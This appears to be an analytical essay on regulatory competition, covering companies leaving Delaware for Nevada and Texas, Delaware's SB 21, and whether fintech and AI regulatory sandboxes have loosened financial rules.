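Nevada offers the most direct test of Cary's fear, because its law protects managers much more than Delaware's does. Since 2001, directors and officers of Nevada companies have had to pay damages for breaking their duties to the company only if they committed intentional misconduct or fraud, or knowingly broke the law. Companies can opt out of this protection, but hardly any do. Nevada also has several laws against hostile takeovers.

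Eldar studied 9,917 public companies between 1995 and 2013, 697 of which had been Nevada companies at some point. Nevada companies had a higher median q than Delaware companies (1.93 against 1.63). But they were also much smaller, with median assets of $17 million against $212 million, and q is least reliable for companies with few recorded assets. Nevada's advantage almost disappeared for a company of average size, and Nevada companies with more than $1 billion in assets had a lower q than their Delaware counterparts.

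Eldar then matched each Nevada company with similar companies from other states. Among the companies that had chosen Nevada law, it was associated with a 7% to 17% higher q. Across all companies, the estimated effect was zero or negative, which suggests that most would gain nothing by reincorporating there.

He also studied companies that moved to Nevada, but had enough share-price data for only about 75 of the 132. Their shares usually rose slightly on the news, but most of the gains were not statistically significant. In a sample of 106 companies, share prices did not fall when Nevada passed its 2001 law. However, about two-thirds of those companies had already adopted similar protection in their own charters, which weakens this result.

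Eldar's explanation is that a small company may lose more from lawsuits and unwanted takeover bids than its shareholders gain from strict duties on managers. In his data, Nevada companies faced a lower risk of lawsuits, and takeover bids for them were more likely to fail. Of the 132 companies that moved, 50 also mentioned Nevada's lower fees as a reason.

Barzuza and Smith are more worried. They found that Nevada companies corrected their published accounts more often than others, a sign of mistakes or misconduct that can cost investors money. Eldar accepts that Nevada companies may be more fragile but doesn't think the law harms them. His matched comparison can't fully resolve the concern, because companies that choose Nevada may differ from their matches in ways he couldn't measure. The legal scholar Jens Dammann suggested that q may be an unreliable measure. At the least, these findings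 give little support to the claim that lenient law badly harms the shareholders of companies that choose it.

### Are good courts worth more than lenient statutes?

Delaware's main advantage may be its courts. Its specialist court for company disputes, the Court of Chancery, has expert judges who decide cases without a jury. Judges' decisions have also created much of the law that matters, including almost all of Delaware's rules on how a board may resist a takeover. Another state can copy a statute in a few months, but it would need decades to build up a similar body of decisions, and lawyers across the country already know Delaware's.

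Nevada's experience fits this idea. Nevada offers managers more protection than Delaware at a lower price, yet it attracted mostly very small companies, and two-thirds of the largest American companies had Delaware charters. If managers mainly wanted lenient rules, large companies should have gone to Nevada. In Eldar's data, Delaware's premium held for both larger and smaller companies, while Nevada's did not.

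None of these studies can separate the value of Delaware's courts from the value of its statutes, because a company that moves there gets both. A court's quality changes slowly, so a good court should also produce a fairly steady premium, but the measured premium has varied widely. Expert courts also have drawbacks. Kamar has suggested that competition gives Delaware a reason to keep its law unpredictable, which leads to unnecessary lawsuits. Small companies that move to Nevada often say they want to avoid being sued. There is therefore better evidence that courts help explain why lawyers choose Delaware than that they make companies more valuable.

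### Why a gain from choosing Delaware doesn't vindicate competition

Bebchuk and colleagues show that even a reliable Delaware premium would not establish that competition benefits investors, because the studies compare Delaware with other states in the same competition. Romano and others have treated such a premium as evidence of that benefit.

A hypothetical company would be worth $100 million if states did not compete for charters. In this example, competition leads every state to protect managers from takeovers, which lowers the company's value to $94 million. Delaware's courts and familiar law add back $2 million, so the company gains about 2% by moving there and is worth $96 million. Its shareholders are right to vote for the move, and researchers would find that it raised the company's value. But the shareholders are still $4 million worse off than they would have been without competition.

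By the same reasoning, studies that find no premium don't refute Winter's argument. If competition improved Delaware's law and other states copied it, companies would be worth more everywhere and no state would have an advantage.

| What competition does | Value without competition | Value in other states | Value in Delaware | Measured Delaware premium | Real effect on a Delaware company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
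| Harms the law everywhere, but Delaware has better courts | $100m | $94m | $96m | About 2% | −$4m |
| Improves the law, and other states copy it | $100m | $106m | $106m | 0 | +$6m |
| Changes nothing | $100m | $100m | $100m | 0 | 0 |

A fair test would require knowing what company law would look like without competition, which nobody can observe. Other countries' laws give some idea of what it might look like. Britain's takeover code stops managers from using defensive tactics against a genuine bid unless shareholders agree. In 2002 none of the 50 states had a rule like this, although many supporters of competition believed that easier takeovers were good for shareholders. Britain differs from the United States in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that competition is the reason.

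### What takeover laws reveal

Takeover laws are better evidence about competition because states differ more on them. Jonathan Karpoff and Paul Malatesta studied 40 anti-takeover laws that 26 states adopted and found that share prices fell by an average of about 0.3% when newspapers first reported the proposals. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania passed much harsher laws, which caused larger losses. Romano, a leading supporter of state competition, wrote of the "dismal track records of most states in takeover regulation".

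Bebchuk and Cohen found that states with more anti-takeover laws kept more of their local companies and attracted more from elsewhere, after allowing for other differences between companies and states. California, which had no such laws, did badly at both. The three states with the harshest laws did not seem to do worse because of them. If Winter were right about this area of law, states that passed anti-takeover laws should have lost companies.

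Supporters of competition reply that states passed these antitakeover laws for reasons other than attracting charters, and that Delaware's own statute is fairly mild. The first point may well be true, since states could have been protecting local employers from a particular bidder. The second is less persuasive, because Delaware's judges allow boards to use the "poison pill", a defence that blocks a bidder from buying control without the board's consent. Companies with this defence have little need for many of the other protections.

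This is the best evidence for Cary's side, though it supports a narrower claim than his. It suggests that competition rewards, or at least doesn't penalize, states that protect managers from takeovers. It offers little evidence about the rest of company law, where managers and shareholders often want the same things.

### Why the measured effects are small and unstable

The effect of Delaware's law on shareholders is hard to measure, probably mainly because state laws are so alike. Every state gives shareholders limited liability and leaves most business decisions to the board, and companies can change many of the remaining rules in their own charters. The effect of any remaining difference is hard to separate from everything else that affects share prices, such as a company's products, interest rates and the quality of its managers.

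Investors may value Delaware's experienced judges but dislike its tolerance of takeover defences, so the total effect is close to zero and changes sign with small changes in the sample. The results also depend on the mix of companies. Eldar notes that small companies accounted for the premium Subramanian found in the 1990s, while Rhee looked only at very large ones.

The studies rule out large effects much more convincingly than small ones. A 5% premium or a comparable loss is hard to reconcile with the later evidence, but a gain or loss of about 1% remains possible, which is still a lot of money for a large company. There is therefore little support for Cary's general race to the bottom as a description of Delaware's effect on share prices, or for the claim that Delaware won by making companies more valuable. The studies of company value provide almost no evidence on whether competition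 improved or worsened the law in all states at once.

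## What happened when companies began to leave Delaware?

Until 2024, large American companies that changed their legal home usually moved to Delaware. Since then, several well-known companies have left, Texas and Nevada have rewritten their laws to attract more of them, and Delaware has loosened its own law to keep the rest. Only a few companies have left so far, but Delaware's reaction is a current example of how a leading jurisdiction responds when its firms threaten to leave.

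### The Tesla ruling

On 30 January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, cancelled a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had granted to Elon Musk in 2018. Shareholders had approved the package, but McCormick found that Musk, who held 21.9% of the shares, had in effect controlled the negotiations (Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers, *Is "DExit" real?*, 2026). She therefore applied the "entire fairness" test, under which the defendants normally have to prove that both the price and the process were fair. In most cases judges apply the much gentler business judgment rule and defer to directors who acted in good faith and informed themselves properly.

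Musk publicly urged companies never to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla moved its legal home to Texas that June. Its shareholders also approved the pay package again, but in December 2024 McCormick refused to reinstate it on the basis of the second vote. A year later, when Tesla had been a Texas company for 18 months, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the package. It ruled that cancelling the whole grant was the wrong remedy because that left Musk unpaid for six years of work.

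In February 2024 another Delaware judge made it harder for companies to leave. TripAdvisor wanted to move to Nevada, whose law would give its controlling shareholder, Greg Maffei, more protection from lawsuits. The judge ruled that the move might have to pass the entire fairness test. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling in February 2025, holding that the benefit to Maffei was too speculative.

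### Delaware changes its law

Less than two weeks after that reversal, Delaware legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), and the governor signed it about five weeks later. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) calls SB 21 the biggest rewrite of the state's company law in more than half a century.

Suppose a founder with 40% of the votes wants the company to buy another business that the founder owns. Before SB 21, the deal could avoid entire fairness review only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Now either approval is enough, unless the founder is buying out the other shareholders. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes no longer counts as a controller, so Musk, with 21.9% of Tesla, would not have been one. The law also makes it harder to challenge a director's independence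 and limits the company records that shareholders can demand before they sue.

Delaware's leaders were open about wanting to protect the state's income from corporate taxes and fees, which bring in more than $2 billion a year, nearly a third of its revenue. Spotlight Delaware (2025), a local news site, reports that the bill's backers said this money was at stake. Potter Anderson, the law firm that later defended the statute for the state, also says that legislators acted amid concern that companies might relocate.

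Delaware had lost little money so far. TripAdvisor paid the state about $250,000 a year. If each of the 16 large companies that left between January 2024 and June 2025 had paid as much, the state would lose $4 million a year, or 0.2% of its corporate revenue. Legislators were reacting to the companies that might leave next, and like the regulators in the Bank of England model, they could not loosen the law for those companies alone.

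A shareholder in Clearway Energy challenged SB 21 under the state constitution. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 27 February 2026, including its application to past deals, according to *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick.

It is hard to say how many companies SB 21 kept in Delaware. MercadoLibre, a large Latin American online retailer, dropped its plan to move to Texas after the law passed. But Foley, another law firm, counted about 49 Delaware companies that proposed leaving between January 2024 and March 2026 and saw no slowdown after SB 21. In *The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026), lawyers said Delaware's efforts had eased the pressure for now, though its judges had only begun to interpret the new law.

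### What Texas and Nevada offered

Texas opened a specialist business court in September 2024 and passed a package of company laws in 2025. The most important, Senate Bill 29, lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set at up to 3% of its shares, before they can bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. At a company worth $100 billion, a 3% minimum is $3 billion, which rules out nearly everyone except founders and the largest funds. A second law, Senate Bill 1057, lets a company restrict shareholder proposals to investors who own 3% of its shares or $1 million worth, and who solicit the holders of two-thirds of the votes.

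Nevada already protected directors from most claims for damages. In May 2025 it added a presumption that a deal with a controlling shareholder is fair if disinterested directors approved it. It also let companies rule out jury trials in disputes over their internal affairs.

According to a lawyer whom Anderson interviewed, Texas cares less about incorporation fees than about getting companies to bring staff and offices. Nevada still competes on lenient law and low fees. The tiny drug maker Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, for instance, expected to replace $200,000 a year in Delaware tax with about $650 in Nevada fees.

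### How many companies left?

Jetley and Mulford's *DExit* (2025) tracks companies worth more than $250 million. In 2022 and 2023, five moved to Delaware and one left. Between January 2024 and June 2025, five moved in and 16 left. *DExit Trends* (2026), a later update by Jetley and Mulford's firm, Analysis Group, puts the total at 33 departures by 1 July 2026. Twelve of those companies left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada.

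*The U.S. Reincorporation Race*, by the proxy adviser ISS, counted 2,686 Delaware companies in mid-2025, or 62.5% of the companies ISS covers. Proxy advisers advise investment funds on how to vote their shares. The 33 departures equal 1.2% of the Delaware total, but the rate among large companies must be higher because that total includes small ones.

The next table covers companies of all sizes, with figures from ISS, the rival adviser Glass Lewis (Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, in *The State of US Reincorporations*) and a running list in LexBlog's *July Reincorporation Update* (2026).

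| Period | Plans to leave Delaware | To Nevada | To Texas | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2025 (ISS) | 18 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| July–December 2025 (Nolledo and colleagues) | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| January–early July 2026 (LexBlog) | 32 | 13 | 16 | 3 |

The jump in 2026 is partly due to a difference in counting. The first two rows include only plans that went to a shareholder vote, while LexBlog also lists moves that needed no vote and at least one that failed. Four of the 32 in LexBlog's count are related energy businesses, none of them corporations, that announced their moves to Texas together. The same list also includes five companies that moved into Delaware.

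Of the 16 businesses on the list bound for Texas, 11 have their headquarters there. None of the 13 bound for Nevada is based in Nevada.

New companies still mostly choose Delaware. Analysis Group found that Delaware's share of initial public offerings worth more than $250 million fell to 77% in 2025 but recovered to 87% in the first half of 2026. The largest of these offerings was by SpaceX, which went public as a Texas company. *DExit: Evidence from 2025 IPOs* (2026) cites a count by the investment bank Houlihan Lokey that put Delaware's 2025 share much lower, at just under 62%. Verstein's *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* found that the number of new Delaware corporations rose sharply in 2025.

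### ExxonMobil and Dell

The two largest moves of 2026 happened within a month of each other. One was ExxonMobil's move from New Jersey to Texas, where it already had its headquarters, so it is not evidence of dissatisfaction with Delaware. On 27 May, 71.3% of votes favoured the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Investors Approve Texas Redomicile Plan* (2026).

ISS and Glass Lewis both advised shareholders to vote against Exxon's move from New Jersey to Texas, and critics feared that Texas law would dilute shareholders' rights. Exxon replied that it would not adopt any optional Texas provision that weakened those rights compared with New Jersey law, though a future board might decide differently. Goodwin's *Read the Fine Print* quotes the promise from Exxon's filing. ISS did not oppose all moves to Texas, and Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Is Headed Home* notes that it had endorsed a smaller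 company's move there only days earlier.

Dell left Delaware for Texas after its shareholders approved the move on 25 June with 97% support. A committee of independent directors had recommended it (Chowdhury 2026, *Dell leaves Delaware, returns home to Texas*). Michael Dell, the founder, controls most of the votes and could have carried the motion alone, but his votes don't account for the whole result. If he cast 60% of the votes, for example, then 37 of the other 40 points were also in favour, or about 93% of outside votes. Most outside votes would have been against the move only if he had cast more than 94% of all votes. Outside shareholders knew they couldn't stop the move, which may have made some of them less inclined to object.

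### What happened to share prices

Khoo and Tallarita compared the share performance of the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with that of the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere, around the first trading day after legislators announced SB 21. After adjusting for size, profitability, debt and other differences, Delaware companies' shares did 1.4% worse, a loss of about $700 billion. The loss was about 1.5 percentage points larger at companies where the biggest voting block exceeded 15%, and 2.3 points larger at companies whose insiders hold shares with extra votes. They also found that actively managed funds cut their holdings of Delaware companies relative to index funds.

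Two economists at the consulting firm Charles River Associates compared the returns of Delaware and other companies in the S&P 500 from the bill's introduction to its signing, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) describes. They found no distinguishable difference, even at companies with extra-vote shares. But their study gave every company equal weight, did not control for size or industry, and covered more than five weeks, long enough for other news to hide a small effect. Khoo and Tallarita's study is better, though Delaware companies differ from others in many ways, and a few days of unusual trading in one industry could produce part of a 1.4% gap.

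Studies of the companies that moved are less informative. *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026), from the Corporate Governance Initiative at Southern Methodist University in Texas, examined 47 companies that announced a move to another state. Their shares fell by an average of 0.22% on the day of the announcement, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample was too small to reliably detect effects below about 1.1%, and changes in governance typically move prices by 0.2% to 0.5%. The project also had to correct many wrong dates and had not yet checked 30 of its companies. Its averages for Texas and Nevada, both losses of more than 1%, don't fit its overall figure. The project's director, Goodwin, had publicly defended Exxon's move.

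### Bidding for managers or correcting costly lawsuits?

Companies that leave say Delaware had become expensive and unpredictable. ATRA's *Corporate Flight from Delaware* (2026), a report from a group that campaigns against excessive litigation, blames erratic rulings and lawsuits that mainly profit lawyers. McCormick awarded $345 million to the lawyers who challenged Musk's pay, though the Supreme Court later cut the sum sharply. If such cases cost companies more than they save, shareholders should want to leave too, and their support for moves averaged 86% in the second half of 2025. Exxon is the best evidence for this view because it has no controlling shareholder, and its investors approved the move against the advice of both main proxy advisers.

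The rival explanation, a version of Cary's argument, is that states compete to protect managers and controlling shareholders from lawsuits. The law professor Bainbridge (2025) found almost all the stated reasons for leaving implausible. The tax saving, for example, matters to Sonoma, which was worth about $6 million, but hardly matters to TripAdvisor. Bainbridge thought that companies with controlling shareholders were the most likely to leave.

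Ten of the 16 large companies that left by June 2025 had an owner with at least a third of the votes. In such companies, the vote of shareholders with no tie to the controller is more informative than the total vote. Maffei held about 43% of TripAdvisor's votes when its first proposal passed in 2023, with minimal support from other shareholders. Coinbase moved to Texas without a meeting, on its controlling shareholder's written consent. Several controlled companies failed to win a majority of the unaffiliated votes in the first half of 2025, according to Nolledo and colleagues. All those that proposed moves in the second half won a majority, including Dillard's, a department store chain, with about 76%.

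Controllers and other significant shareholders also became less prominent, featuring in 55% of the proposals in the spring 2025 voting season but only 29% in the following six months. If widely held companies keep leaving with their investors' support, protecting controllers will explain less of the movement. A proposal can fail without much opposition. Archer Aviation's proposed move to Texas won more than 80% of the votes cast but failed because it needed a majority of all shares, and the owners of about 200 million shares had given their brokers no instructions.

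A company's choices after it moves also matter. Tesla and Dillard's adopted the 3% threshold for lawsuits, while Exxon promised not to use such options. A company that moves mainly to be governed where it operates does not need the threshold. Adopting it makes directors harder to sue, whether or not the suits are frivolous.

SB 21 fits the second explanation better than the first. Its backers say it only corrected recent court decisions, including a 2024 ruling about the dating company Match, which confirmed that deals with controllers needed both approvals. If that requirement were costing shareholders money, the share prices of Delaware companies should have fallen after the ruling. Khoo and Tallarita found that prices reacted little or not at all, then fell when the legislature removed the requirement, with the largest losses where insiders had the most power. Investors may have expected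 the Match decision, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a reform that shareholders wanted.

Delaware has not matched its rivals on everything. In September 2025 the SEC stopped objecting to companies that force investors to take securities claims to private arbitration. According to Manesh (2026), in *Rebuttal to "Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses"*, Texas and Nevada have no rule against this, but Delaware law still bars it. Two lawyers at the firm Freshfields read the Delaware statute differently.

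Shareholder proposals may be the next subject of competition. Federal rules have largely governed them for 80 years, but the SEC is preparing to hand the matter back to the states. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that investor advocates fear a race to the bottom. Hunter (2026), *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game*, reports that the lawyers' council that drafts most changes to Delaware's company law took up the question on 9 November 2026. Texas already lets companies limit proposals to shareholders who hold at least 3% or $1 million of their stock. If Delaware adopted a similar rule, it would be a clearer case of competition than SB 21, because there is no recent Delaware ruling on the subject for legislators to correct.

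## Did fintech sandboxes loosen financial rules?

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test products under relaxed or tailored rules and close supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first one in 2016 for financial technology (fintech). More than 50 jurisdictions had set up or announced their own by early 2020, and several governments now run or plan sandboxes for AI.

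In principle, a sandbox makes it easier for a regulator to compete for firms, because it can loosen rules for chosen firms instead of for everyone. The British sandbox has loosened rules only a little, for about 200 firms, but Canada's temporary relief for crypto trading platforms became permanent. Researchers have barely tested whether rivalry between countries has made sandboxes laxer.

### How the British sandbox works

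Suppose a start-up has built an app that finds cheaper loans for people in debt and wants to test it on 500 customers. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions. The app must be for the UK market, and it must be more than a superficial variation on existing products. It should give consumers a better deal without exposing them to undue risk. The firm must be ready to start, with a testing plan and a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong. It must also need the FCA's support, so a firm that already has a dedicated supervisor to answer its questions is less likely to qualify.

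The FCA aims to screen applications within two to three weeks. A panel of senior staff then takes 8 to 12 weeks to decide, and rejected firms can't appeal, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. Tests last up to about six months. The FCA's 2022 sandbox guide rules out tests that involve taking deposits, underwriting insurance or running certain trading venues, because the rules for those businesses are complex.

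The FCA states on its *Regulatory Sandbox* page that the sandbox is "not regulatory exempt". A firm still needs a licence for any activity that normally requires one, and the FCA can then help it in several ways.

| Tool | What the firm gets | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted authorisation | A licence for the agreed test, through a simpler process | The normal fee applies, and the FCA may cap the number or type of customers |
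| Guidance | The FCA's reading of its rules for this product | The FCA can change its mind about informal advice |
| Waiver | The FCA drops or modifies one of its own rules for the test | The FCA can't waive national or international law |
| "No enforcement action" letter | A promise that the FCA won't discipline the firm over an agreed matter | It lasts only for the test, and customers can still claim compensation |

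When the test ends, the firm reports its results and can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions on its licence. The other relief expires then, so a firm that carries on has to follow the ordinary rules.

### What firms found when they joined

FCA officials promised not to lower consumer protection in the sandbox, but they also said they could waive rules. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (Fahy, 2022) explains that both could be true because the FCA sets broad standards, and what a firm must do to meet them depends on the risk it creates. A firm with 50 customers can meet the same standard with fewer safeguards than a firm with 5,000.

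Fahy read everything the FCA had published about the sandbox, interviewed 21 fintech firms (15 participants and 6 others) and collected questionnaires from 32. Existing rules had rarely made testing illegal, and the sandbox's main benefit was cheaper testing. Some firms had expected to test without a licence but soon learned they needed one, and several thought the sandbox was no quicker or easier than an ordinary licence application.

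One-third of the firms that answered the questionnaire wanted to join the sandbox to make sure they were complying with the law, twice as many as wanted a cheaper, easier or quicker licence. Several firms redesigned their products after FCA staff explained which rules the original version would trigger. Fahy therefore describes the sandbox as an active form of supervision that brings new firms into the regulated market.

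In the same interviews, Fahy found that firms decided much of what compliance would mean for their own products, while the FCA responded with broad guidance. Fahy worries that this gives firms a chance to shape the requirements to suit themselves. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do, because a firm whose test fails doesn't have to explain why. Fahy's evidence also comes only from small and medium-sized firms, which had little reason to report harm to their customers.

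### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, compared British firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that entered later. The FCA eventually admitted all of these firms, so the comparison is fairer than one with ordinary start-ups, which may have had weaker products.

Firms raised 15% more capital, or about $700,000 more, in the two years after they entered a sandbox. Their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%, so a firm with a 20% chance would have a 30% chance. Sandbox firms were also more likely than comparable firms to survive, and they registered substantially more patents.

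Small and young firms gained more, and the extra money came especially from foreign and first-time investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. These patterns suggest that the sandbox helped by reassuring investors who couldn't judge whether a firm was likely to break the rules.

The comparison doesn't fully account for timing, because a firm may apply just when it is ready to raise money anyway. The law professor Hilary Allen, in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), points out that the study also doesn't rule out that investors treated admission as official approval. If they did, some of the extra money might otherwise have gone to similar firms that the FCA didn't admit. Neither reassurance nor official approval depends on looser rules, so the study is weak evidence that deregulation helped these firms.

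Buckley, Arner and colleagues (2020) found in *Building FinTech Ecosystems* that 17 (27%) of the 63 young firms in the first four groups the FCA admitted were no longer operating. The FCA had reported that about 80% of firms that completed their tests were still operating, but its figure included established banks such as HSBC and Barclays. Start-ups often fail, and Buckley and colleagues had no comparison group, so their figure doesn't contradict the finding that sandbox firms survived more often than similar firms.

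### Many sandboxes, few firms

The same researchers counted four jurisdictions that announced their first financial sandbox in 2016, 13 in 2017 and 23 in 2018. Germany, Luxembourg and most American regulators did not adopt one. More recently, the ScaleUp Institute, a British group that supports growing companies, put the worldwide total at 199 sandboxes in 92 countries in its profile of the scheme, *FCA Regulatory Sandbox*.

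Most British financial firms never took part in the sandbox. Its first five groups contained 117 firms, while the UK had more than 60,000 licensed financial institutions. Even if the FCA had suspended every rule for those 117, about 0.2% of the total, the rules for most firms would have been hardly any less strict. Arizona opened the first American state sandbox in 2018, and by April 2025 only 14 firms had used it.

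Buckley and colleagues think a sandbox is useful to a regulator mainly because it signals that the regulator is open to new ideas. Officials have said plainly that they want to attract business. Knight and Mitchell (2020), in *The Sandbox Paradox*, quote the FCA's wish that Britain should "continue to be an attractive market" for innovative firms, and Utah's aim of attracting new products to its financial sector. At least in stated intentions, this meets the second of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for competition. There is much less evidence for the first, that firms move in response. Foreign investors put more money into British sandbox firms, but that doesn't show that any firm relocated to join.

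### Allen's prediction

Allen (2019), in *Sandbox Boundaries*, predicted that sandboxes would loosen rules further as countries competed harder for fintech business. Firms could take their tests to the country that offered the most relief, and other regulators would have to match that relief. Allen also expected rivalry to discourage regulators from sharing what they had learned, because a regulator that wants its own sandbox firms to succeed has little reason to help a foreign regulator supervising their competitors.

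Sandboxes relax the rules for entering a particular market, which weakens the first part of this argument. The FCA admits only products meant for the UK market, so a firm can't use a lenient sandbox in Singapore to reach customers in Manchester. A start-up may still choose its first market partly because the sandbox there is lenient, and some will stay where they started.

Six years later, Allen's review of the first decade of sandboxes found evidence that they help the firms that take part, but almost no evidence on whether they help or harm consumers, or whether they lead to better regulation.

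The record on cooperation is poor. In 2020 the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators, invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. There has been no second round. The main obstacles seem to have been practical, since firms had to satisfy different requirements in each country and the lead regulators had to manage 38 applications and 23 participating authorities. This supports Allen's warning about coordination better than the prediction that regulators would keep information from one another.

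Allen also argues that common rules would make joint tests easier but would remove a country's chance to stand out as the most welcoming.

### Temporary relief in Canada

The best example of a sandbox permanently loosening rules comes from Canada. Allen's review draws on a study by the law professor Doug Sarro of provincial securities regulators that admitted crypto trading platforms to their sandboxes. The platforms were supposed to comply with the full rules when they left, but they still couldn't, and enforcing the rules would in effect have shut them down. The regulators made the exemptions permanent instead.

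The regulators designed special protections for the platforms' customers, but Sarro found that these tended to address only risks that resembled familiar ones or had already caused serious, well-publicised harm. By the end of the test, a platform has staff and customers who would lose out if it closed, so a regulator may find it much harder to refuse an exemption then than at the start.

Competition may have contributed. Sarro suggests that stopping the platforms could have interfered with the regulators' efforts to appear friendly to innovation, and Ontario's regulator has a legal duty to consider innovation. But regulators can want to appear friendly to innovation without responding to a rival's looser scheme. The case shows that sandbox relief can outlast the sandbox, though it is unclear how much foreign competition contributed.

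### The case for sandboxes

Supporters argue that critics should compare sandboxes with what firms would do without them. Many new products fall into gaps in the law, so a firm might otherwise launch with no supervision, or give up because nobody could tell it what the law required. A sandbox can therefore subject a firm to stricter oversight. Fahy's interviews support this, since some firms had refused to test their products until they knew which rules applied.

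Regulators may also learn from sandboxes. Knight and Mitchell count fast learning among the greatest potential benefits of sandboxes, because officials can watch a product with a few hundred users and correct mistakes early. According to Fahy, the FCA said its sandbox tests helped it develop its approach to cryptoassets. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, makes a similar case for AI. The European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Ringe argues that regulators can adjust a sandbox much faster than legislators can amend a statute.

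Allen replies that regulators can learn by talking to firms, without relaxing any rules. What they learn in a sandbox is also skewed, because they don't see firms that already comply or firms that insist the law doesn't apply to them. Buckley and colleagues found that "innovation hubs", offices where firms can ask regulators for guidance, usually provide most of the benefit. A 2019 report for the United Nations' adviser on financial inclusion reached much the same conclusion. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for it said they had significantly underestimated the cost of running a sandbox.

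Knight and Mitchell, who are sympathetic to sandboxes, identify a problem that better design can reduce but not remove. Firms won't apply unless the relief is valuable, but valuable relief gives the firms that get it an advantage over competitors that don't.

The evidence that sandboxes helped firms by giving guidance is much stronger than the evidence that they helped by waiving rules. Firms valued advice, introductions to banks and the credibility that came with admission. None of the studies isolates the effect of waiving a rule.

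### What would a race to the bottom look like?

If countries were undercutting one another, entry terms should loosen over time, but in Britain they have barely changed. The FCA lists the same five conditions now as in 2022, except that a "need for sandbox" has become a "need for support". The FCA made it easier to apply in August 2021, when it began to take applications all year round. But an earlier version of the ScaleUp Institute profile shows that after that change it selected only 22 of 113 applicants, or 19%. Over the scheme's whole life it has accepted more than 200 of over 630, or about 32%. Later applicants may have been weaker, but these figures don't suggest that the FCA lowered its standards.

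Singapore moved towards easier entry in 2018, when it proposed another sandbox with fast-track approval, two years after opening its first. But this is only one case, and faster approval isn't necessarily laxer. Nobody seems to have compared entry terms across countries over time.

A race to the bottom should also produce more harm to consumers. Allen's review cites no study that compares losses, complaints or fraud among sandbox firms' customers with those at similar firms. In 2017 the FCA listed consumer protection as one of the sandbox's successes, partly because its staff had worked with firms to design safeguards. This is better evidence of the FCA's effort than of what happened to customers.

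Australia's sandbox let eligible firms test without a licence, while Britain's required one. Yet by early 2020 Buckley and colleagues could find only seven firms that had used Australia's. This suggests that firms cared more about help from a well-regarded regulator than about escaping a licence, although the comparison is rough because Australia's financial industry is much smaller than Britain's. Many countries also copied Britain's fairly demanding scheme rather than the laxest one. The ScaleUp Institute's earlier profile counted 23 sandboxes on the British model.

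The rapid spread of sandboxes is poor evidence either way, since many countries may simply have thought the British had a good idea.

### What AI sandboxes relax

Financial regulators have mostly fitted AI into existing schemes. The FCA invites applications involving AI and offers those firms the same tools as any other. Allen notes that Singapore has also considered financial uses of AI in its fintech sandbox. The Monetary Authority of Singapore can relax some of its own requirements during a test. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority opened a sandbox for generative AI in 2024. Its main attraction is support, since it gives banks computing power, technical help and feedback from supervisors. The privacy regulators in Britain and Norway run separate AI sandboxes.

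The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox or join another country's. Under Article 57, authorities can't impose administrative fines on a firm that sticks to its agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The firm remains liable for any damage it causes, and the authorities can suspend a test if they can't reduce a serious risk. The article gives them no general power to waive the Act's requirements.

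These sandboxes could still encourage regulatory arbitrage within the EU. A firm that completes a test receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance, and the bodies that assess AI products must take it into account. Testing under a lenient national authority could therefore benefit a product in other member states, which doesn't happen with the FCA's sandbox. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) warns that firms might deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes.

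The Act is meant to prevent this by requiring the European Commission to write common rules for all the sandboxes, including on who can enter. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 but had not adopted it by April 2026. Firms also had little choice of sandbox in August 2025, because only Spain's was running. It took in 12 high-risk AI systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to publish guidance on complying with the Act, the kind of result supporters of sandboxes hope for. The EU has since postponed the deadline for the other countries' sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027.

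Other proposals would let governments suspend laws. In the US Congress, the SANDBOX Act would allow AI companies to seek relief from federal regulations. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026).

The British government announced a similar power in May 2026 as part of its Regulating for Growth Bill. It plans to change or suspend laws temporarily for approved firms, and to make the change permanent if tests show that it is safe and effective, according to *Regulatory Sandboxes*, its pamphlet for businesses. An AI Growth Lab would use the power for AI products in several industries. Financial services would be among the first industries included, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

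Competition is part of the government's case for the new powers. The pamphlet argues that regulatory barriers weaken Britain's global competitiveness, and Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* reports that ministers cited schemes in Singapore and Canada as models. The new powers are therefore a better candidate for competitive deregulation than the FCA's sandbox. They could still turn out to be a correction of outdated rules, because some laws assume that a human does a job that software can now do safely. A government might want to change those laws even if no firm could move abroad.

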